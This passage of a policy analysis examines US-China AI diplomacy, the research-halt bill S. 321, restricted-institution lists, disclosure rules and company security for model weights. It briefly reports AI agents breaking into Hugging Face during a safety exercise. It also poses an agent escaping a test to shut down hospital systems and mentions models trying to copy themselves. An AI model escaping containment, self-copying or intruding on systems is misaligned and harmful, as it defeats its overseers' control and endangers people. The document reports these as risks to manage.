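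When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two agreements. The White House calls the talks the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability.

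Bessent was more specific on November 10, when he said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But China's public summary did not list testing or human control as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

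Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise that summer. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. This is an obstacle because a government can't pass on a warning it never received.

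The next session of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN. No public account of the session or its results seems to have appeared by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

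That would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. No written statement from the meeting mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### What S. 321 would forbid

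S. 321 applies to every "United States person", which includes all American citizens, and it treats the Chinese government as an entity of concern. Read literally, the bill would make it an offence for an American official to give a Chinese ministry information relating to AI research. Courts would probably be reluctant to apply it to officials carrying out authorised diplomacy, and an administration would be very unlikely to prosecute negotiators for talks it had ordered. Companies and university scientists would have much less protection.

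| What the Americans share with Chinese officials | If an American official shares it | If an American company or scientist shares it |
|---|---|---|
| A bare warning that an AI agent has broken into a Chinese system | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| How the model behaved during an internal test and what stopped it | Forbidden on the wording, though prosecution is unlikely | Forbidden |
| Methods for testing models before release | Forbidden on the wording, though prosecution is unlikely | Forbidden |
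| A promise to keep humans in command | Allowed | Allowed |
| A joint test of a model | Forbidden on the wording, though prosecution is unlikely | Forbidden |

The people who know most about a serious incident will usually work for the company whose model caused it. Under S. 321 they couldn't explain the details to Chinese investigators. They could brief the Treasury, but a cautious lawyer might object even to the briefing, because the bill also bans helping someone else make a forbidden transfer. A British scientist at a British university could still talk to Chinese officials, but would rarely know what had gone wrong inside an American laboratory.

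The SAFE Research Act would not affect talks between governments, but a professor who wrote a safety paper with someone at Tsinghua could lose federal grants.

An exception to S. 321 would work better if it named the permitted activities instead of using the word "safety". It could cover incident reports, research on verification, and tests unrelated to weapons or hacking. It could also require researchers to publish their results and keep model weights and unreleased models out of the project. Chinese partners would still pick up some tacit knowledge, but less than in ordinary joint research. The exception could require advance approval for projects, but it should not for incident reports, because a warning delayed by licensing may arrive too late.

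The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Few AI safety methods can be separated so easily from the model they apply to.

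### Preventing a misunderstanding

If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and shut down a hospital's computers in Shanghai, Chinese investigators who traced the traffic to an American data centre would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche warns in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting such events and could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

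Washington's assurance that an incident was an accident would help only if Beijing believed it, and an attacker would give the same assurance. Officials would have better grounds for trust if they had already exchanged details of several minor incidents and found them to be true. This is a good reason to start these exchanges before an emergency, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to do in *Before the first AI crisis*.

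A government can refuse to use an existing channel during a dispute. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue runs alongside the trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it too.

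Contact could also show Americans how far Chinese AI has advanced. It adds little for released models, because anyone can download Qwen or Kimi and test it. It could reveal more about unreleased systems and the problems holding Chinese laboratories back, but Chinese participants have the most reason to keep quiet about those subjects. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help each government understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence. But he also thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA.

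### Leaks and cover

The country that is ahead usually has more to lose from a frank conversation. Even a question can reveal something. An American who asks whether a Chinese model has ever tried to copy itself, for example, may be disclosing that an American model has. Triolo thinks the incident channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan, the Brookings China specialist, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

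Safety talks could also be cover for other aims. A Chinese laboratory might send engineers whose real purpose was to learn about training methods, or Beijing might press for limits on American AI while its own companies kept going. Trump seems to suspect the latter. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News. The suspicion is reasonable, but Washington could also use the talks as cover, by pointing to them whenever someone asked why it had so few rules for its own AI companies.

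The experts VOA interviewed describe modest aims, such as notifying each other of incidents and comparing views of the risks. Such talks should leak very little. Joint testing of advanced models could leak much more, so it deserves stricter treatment.

### Checking an agreed stop

Some politicians want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA. An American ban would not bind China, so a worldwide stop would need an agreement. Neither country would rely on one for long without a way to check that the other was complying.

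One approach would be to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would then have to know how many chips each country had, and whether a developer had split a large training run between several sites or disguised it as running models for customers. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for checking this are still at an early stage.

Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. China would suspect that meters designed only by American engineers sent more than the totals back to the United States, while Americans would suspect that meters designed only by Chinese engineers undercounted. Bucknall and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation should begin with the lowest layers of the technology, so that each side can check the layers everything else depends on.

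Nuclear testing offers a useful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not come into force for 16 years, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

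S. 321 would forbid American scientists outside government from running a similar experiment at a Chinese data centre. Congress could change the law once an agreement was close, but the equipment might take years to develop and test. If a frightening incident suddenly made both governments willing to stop, each might have no way to check that the other had stopped.

The two countries could do some of the work separately, or through scientists in a neutral country such as Switzerland, and then examine each other's published designs. That would reduce the delay, but it would be a poor substitute for testing the equipment where inspectors would have to use it.

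People who think China would cheat on any agreement, or that the United States should simply win the race, will not see this as much of a loss. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so his administration is unlikely to seek a stop. A later administration might. An exception for verification research would preserve that option and give away less than most other joint work on AI.

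## Would narrower restrictions work better?

A full halt with an exception for safety research would still allow a few projects, while a list-based restriction would bar only work with certain partners. The United States has had such lists for years, and in 2026 federal agencies began making much more funding conditional on them. The lists can end some of the university research that supporters of a halt object to, with fewer drawbacks than S. 321. But they hardly affect the companies that do most frontier AI research, whose secrets need a different kind of protection.

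### The 1286 list

The Pentagon's 1286 list takes its name from a section of the defence bill for fiscal 2019. The list began with the "Seven Sons" universities, a few military academies and a handful of Russian and Iranian institutions, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. Later versions added dozens of academies and defence laboratories, and in 2025 the Pentagon began listing civilian universities. The July 2026 version names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

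The newest Chinese additions include Fudan, Shandong and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Kharon found that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong had worked on hypersonic weapons and that at least five of the university's schools held licences for military-quality research or products. These findings are stronger evidence of military ties than a shared supervising agency is, but they are weak evidence about the university's machine-learning papers.

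The list's coverage of AI research is patchy. The Defense Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and, in Russia, Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. It doesn't include Peking University, Zhejiang University or BIGAI, which says it aims to build AGI. The only part of Tsinghua on it is a centre for international security and strategy, so the university's computer scientists aren't covered.

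Since fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution. Using a listed institution's equipment counts as collaboration, and the rule applies to all of a university's employees. For example, a robotics professor in Texas who borrowed a robot arm from the Harbin Institute of Technology could lose a Navy grant, even if nobody in Harbin saw the results.

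It is less clear how much funding a university could lose. The Pentagon describes the rule as a ban on funding the research. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) describes it as a ban on funding universities that do such research, which could cost a university far more than one grant. A cautious compliance office will assume the broader ban. But Congress has also required the Pentagon to notify people it suspects of knowingly working with listed institutions and to let them appeal. S. 321, which makes forfeiture automatic, has no such requirements.

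In April 2026 the Pentagon extended the ban on collaboration to any entity on a US government restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). Those lists include companies. The committee also reported that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its separate "1260H" list of Chinese military companies in June.

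### What the audits ended

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their ties with listed institutions and with "rebranded" Confucius Institutes. To stay eligible for federal research money, each had to audit its foreign collaborations, work out whether they exposed sensitive research, and end the problematic ones. The Department of War (2026) set a deadline of August 31. ABC News reported the order on August 18 in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), so the universities may have had only about two weeks.

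On October 19 the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified, through more than 80 "termination-related actions", an average of fewer than three per university. Some were "precautionary terminations" of ties with institutions that weren't on the list, according to the full announcement in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not publish the names of all 30 universities. The Pentagon praised seven of them for going "above and beyond".

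Virginia Tech was one of the seven, and its case suggests that the total overstates what changed. It had already decided in 2025 to close its joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University, which is on the list, and had stopped admitting students. Those enrolled could have continued until 2029, but the programme will now close after the current academic year, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). The Pentagon had also flagged recent papers written with Shandong University. Virginia Tech replied that active collaboration had ended in 2019 and that the papers came from earlier work.

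So the audits ended a course that was already closing and found a partnership that had ended seven years earlier. Other universities may have given up more. The audits show that a threat to funding makes universities act within weeks, without a prosecution or a new law. NASA's experience with the Wolf Amendment suggests that universities would have done much less if nobody had checked.

### When does a list become a halt?

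On October 1, 2026, John Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add 58 Chinese universities and 62 laboratories to the list, which would nearly double it. The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*, a Reuters story, reports that several work on AI, chips or quantum computing and that Tsinghua is among them. The chief executives of Nvidia, Apple and AMD sit on the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school.

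Moolenaar also wanted to list 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 22 talent programmes and the China Scholarship Council, according to UA.News' *US committee chair urges Pentagon to list 120 Chinese institutions*. The council pays for Chinese students to study abroad, and Moolenaar wrote in his letter that they must report on their progress to a Chinese embassy or consulate every three months. Listing the council and its scholars could have a greater effect than listing another university, because many of its scholars already work in American laboratories. An American professor could then break the rule by working with a student at their own university.

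China's Commerce Ministry responded on October 23 that the US was "coercing US research institutions to take sides" and would weaken American science, according to The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*. In July the ministry had promised to support the institutions on the list (summarized in MLex's *China vows support for research institutions targeted by US sanctions*, 2026). China went further over the 1260H list, sanctioning American companies in response to the June additions, Kharon reports.

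The share of joint AI papers with at least one author at a listed institution is a better measure of how close the list is to a full halt than the number of names. A list of 250 would leave most of China's universities open, but Americans write few AI papers with provincial teachers' colleges. The share can also rise quickly as the list grows, because many papers involve several institutions. If listed institutions made up 40% of the Chinese partners on joint papers, and each paper had two independently chosen Chinese partners, 64% of the papers would include a listed one. Checking the 141 joint papers that WIRED found at NeurIPS could provide a real figure.

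If that share reached 90% or so, the list would in effect be a full halt for scientists who depend on federal money. They might stop collaborating before then, because a doctorate takes about five years and the Pentagon updates its list roughly every year. A professor choosing a partner in Beijing has to guess which universities will still be off the list in 2031. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the government tends to start with targets that are easy to defend "and then it broadens restrictions to have greater impact". Universities that expect this have good reason to avoid China altogether, as the precautionary terminations suggest.

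A draft rule that the White House budget office published with 41 agencies in May 2026 would stop recipients of federal grants from using federal money to collaborate with "covered foreign countries", unless a statute or an agency head allowed it. Recipients could still use other money. According to Schwabe's *New Grant Regulations from OMB*, a law firm's summary, the rule would extend restrictions like the Wolf Amendment across the government. It would also cover multilateral projects, so adding a British co-author would no longer exempt a paper from the ban.

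That would amount to a full halt on federally funded research with the countries it covers. Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicist who organised the letter against the SAFE Research Act, told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that he would "lose a lot". The draft had drawn nearly 300,000 comments by mid-July, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The budget office had hoped to put it into effect by October 1, but it was still a proposal in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026).

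### Moolenaar's bill

The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May, would apply the list-based approach to every federal agency. It would ban using federal research awards to collaborate with any entity on a US restricted list, or with "an individual associated with" such an entity. The bill names 14 lists, including the 1286 and 1260H lists, and covers any similar list that the president or certain cabinet members designate.

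The proposed SIRA Act defines collaboration broadly, to include co-writing papers, co-supervising students, hosting visiting scholars, sharing data and giving access to software. The head of an agency could add "any other arrangement". Choate's *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this definition covers routine activities.

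The reference to software is awkward for AI researchers because Alibaba is now on the 1260H list and many Americans use its Qwen models. Downloading Qwen probably isn't collaboration, since nobody at Alibaba takes part, but asking Alibaba's engineers to help fix a problem with it might be. The bill leaves such details to guidance from the White House science office, which would also have to explain what "associated" means. A student who once interned at Huawei shouldn't count as associated, but nothing in the text rules that out.

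The waivers are more generous than those in the SAFE Research Act. An agency head could approve a project on national security grounds, or because it was essential for a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose that the researchers couldn't reasonably achieve any other way. The agency would have 30 days to tell Congress who had received the waiver and why. A joint study of bird flu could probably qualify, but a paper on training methods might not, because the Americans could usually do the work without the Chinese partner, though more slowly.

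The bill would penalize far fewer activities than Moolenaar's earlier proposal. It has no five-year look-back, so past co-authorship wouldn't disqualify a researcher, and it restricts how researchers use federal money rather than their associations. AIP's tracking page, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the Senate version. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if it isn't enacted.

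### The National Science Foundation's policy

Much of what the bill proposes may take effect without Congress. On July 8, 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large share of academic computer science, announced that it would ban spending its money on research with restricted entities or their employees. The policy draws on 12 lists of these entities, according to Ohio State University. The agency planned to introduce it in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1.

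The leading researchers on an NSF award could not hold a position at a listed institution or take research money from one. They and their universities would have to certify that they meet this rule when they apply. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that a false certification could violate the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses and allows whistleblowers to sue.

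NSF did not define collaboration when it announced the policy. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that the agency seemed to be interpreting the word broadly and that co-authorship might count. A professor could therefore have to stop work on a paper with a former student who now works at Fudan.

SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which excerpts a report in Science, says the policy covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions". That seems too strong if it means every university in China, but it may be close to true of the ones that American scientists work with. In 2024, NSF began testing a system for weighing each project's risks against its benefits. Science reports that the agency has since given up on that approach. NSF now says its existing measures are "not sufficient".

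Supporters had some reason to be impatient. In March 2026, Moolenaar alleged that several recipients of NSF grants for improving research security had worked with scholars linked to the Chinese military, according to FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's press release *Moolenaar* (2026) states that most research universities had not voluntarily adopted a ban, despite years of warnings.

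### Renamed laboratories and missing names

Supporters of a full halt object that a listed institution can change its name or have an unlisted one collaborate in its place. The 1286 list provides some evidence for this, as it gives eight alternative names for one antenna laboratory at Xidian University, and some of them don't mention defence. The names may be different translations rather than attempts to hide, but they would make it just as hard for an American to check a co-author's affiliation.

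Listing only part of an institution makes a restriction even easier to evade. The Pentagon has listed one image-processing laboratory at Huazhong University of Science and Technology but not the university itself. A member of that laboratory could name only the university as their affiliation on a paper, and a computer search would not flag it.

The list also contains mistakes. It misspells Xi'an Jiaotong University as "Jiatong", so software that looks for exact matches could miss it. It treats Xi'an University of Technology as another name for Xi'an Technological University, a separate institution, so a university could drop a lawful partner by accident. The "fiscal year 2025" list came out in July 2026, almost ten months after that fiscal year ended, which is long enough for a new laboratory to finish a project.

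A ban on every institution in China would solve most of these problems, since an institution there couldn't evade it by changing its name. But it wouldn't stop someone from setting up a company in Singapore, and the Pentagon could fix much of the rest with less drastic changes. It could list whole universities when their defence laboratories share staff with other departments, give each institution an identification number and publish corrections every month. These changes would make the list longer, though, and so bring it closer to a full halt on cooperation.

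### How much research do these rules reach?

Funding rules don't cover most AGI-enabling research because the government doesn't pay for it. Stanford's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies. By that measure, rules on university grants could affect at most about a tenth of the work, and only projects with a Chinese or Russian partner. Companies hold federal research contracts too, but Moolenaar's bill would restrict only work done under those contracts.

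The rules don't cover most joint papers either. The House committee found 695 AI papers with Pentagon funding over 11 years, or about 63 a year. Stanford counted 9,660 joint AI papers for 2021, so Pentagon money seems to have supported fewer than 1% of them.

The committee's government-wide total of more than 70,000 papers covers every field. If 8% were about AI, as with the Pentagon's papers, and the total covers about the same period, the government funded roughly 500 AI papers a year, or 5% of the 2021 figure. The real share could be several times higher, because NSF funds more computer science than the Pentagon does and scientists often forget to acknowledge grants. Even if it were 15%, most joint AI papers would have no federal funding to withdraw.

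Restrictions tied to federal funding affect more people than they directly cover, because a professor who needs NSF money for one project may drop a Chinese partner from all of them. Scientists at Google or Microsoft don't face that pressure. Even S. 321, which would cover privately funded work, would do little to protect what an American company discovers on its own.

### Disclosure

A government can also require scientists to disclose their foreign ties without banning those ties. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum issued in January 2021, led to a common form on which applicants for federal grants report their positions and all their research support, including in-kind support such as free use of a laboratory. AAU reports that six major agencies, including NSF and the Pentagon, were using the form by February 2026.

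The second part of the policy has moved more slowly. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money are supposed to certify that they have a security programme covering matters such as foreign travel and cybersecurity. Five years after the memorandum, agencies had still not put the requirement into effect.

Disclosure rules work best for money, because payments leave records. If a professor draws a second salary from a university in Wuhan, an American university can compare the contract and bank transfers with what the professor reported. In August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle claims that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, Military Times reports. A separate law requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts. In July, the Department of Education announced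 in *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026) that it plans to name 92 funders that appear on US government lists and to link their payments to particular universities.

If a professor has to disclose a visiting post in China, a funding agency can ask what the professor discussed there, or decide that the professor shouldn't run a sensitive project. The disclosure form itself won't record private conversations. Disclosure takes honest scientists little more than time, as long as officials don't treat every disclosed tie as a sign of disloyalty. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese descent would doubt that officials will show that restraint.

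### Protecting secrets inside companies

The most valuable secrets at AI companies are model weights and unpublished training methods, and they need different protection.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. If a company lets the computers storing them send out only one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to copy them over the network, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced controls of this kind, along with a rule that more than one person must approve certain kinds of access.

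A training method can fit on a page, so a limit on traffic does not protect it. The company has to restrict who learns it. OpenAI reportedly did this while developing its o1 model, when staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. This slows research, since an engineer who could have solved a problem in five minutes may never hear about it.

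Companies can base these limits on what each job requires, which avoids the trouble the Commerce Department caused in June 2026 when it restricted access by nationality. For example, a Chinese engineer working on the training run needs to see the method, but an American in sales doesn't. Linwei Ding's theft from Google also gives companies good reason to watch for unusual copying by insiders.

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, set out five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the most capable governments even when they make the theft a priority. RAND thought the fifth level was not yet possible, and that reaching it would take years and require help from intelligence agencies. So company security can't yet keep out a determined Chinese or Russian intelligence service, though it can make theft slower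 and more expensive.

Some companies also refuse Chinese customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses more than half owned by companies from places where it doesn't sell its models, including China and Russia, wherever those businesses operate. Until then, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic expected the change to reduce its revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars.

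The ban evidently didn't keep everyone out. US agencies later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Anthropic released nine months after the change. A reseller can hide who the real customer is, and a company in which a Chinese investor holds 49% passes the ownership test. The ban gives Anthropic clear grounds to close prohibited accounts, but they are hard to find.

### Comparing them with a full halt

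The table compares these measures with a ban like S. 321. The coverage figure for lists is the rough estimate from the committee's paper counts.

| Measure | Coverage | Main cost | Enforceability | Likely allied support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Joint AI work with anyone in China, whoever pays | Lost partners, lost talent and fear among scientists | Hard for private projects | Low |
| Lists tied to federal money | Perhaps 5 to 15% of joint AI papers | Lost partners; grows with the list | Fairly easy, though names can mislead | Good while lists are short |
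| Disclosure | Foreign jobs, grants and gifts | Paperwork | Good for money, poor for conversations | Good |
| Company security and access limits | Weights and unpublished methods | Slower research and expensive systems | Depends on each company | Not needed inside American companies |
| Bans on Chinese-owned customers | Lawful purchases of model access | Lost sales | Weak against resellers | Good if allied customers keep access |

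Allies already use their own lists and screening, so Washington would be asking them to expand a practice they accept. Military Times reports that in September 2026 the British government ordered universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which British security services believe is a front for espionage. China denied the allegation. A British minister can defend an order against one named institute much more easily than a ban on working with every university in China.

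Company security protects more AGI-enabling knowledge than any of the other measures because it covers research that never involves a foreign partner. A full halt would also protect know-how that Americans share willingly, though disclosure rules and lists of restricted institutions already cover some of that. Combining the narrower measures would still leave gaps, mainly privately funded work with unlisted Chinese institutions.

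Companies may not spend enough on security if nobody makes them. A company loses some sales if its model weights are stolen, but if a foreign army uses the model, others are harmed too. The government could make a minimum level of security a condition of its AI contracts and pay outside experts to test it. This would mean inspecting a handful of companies rather than the thousands of scientists a ban on joint research would cover.
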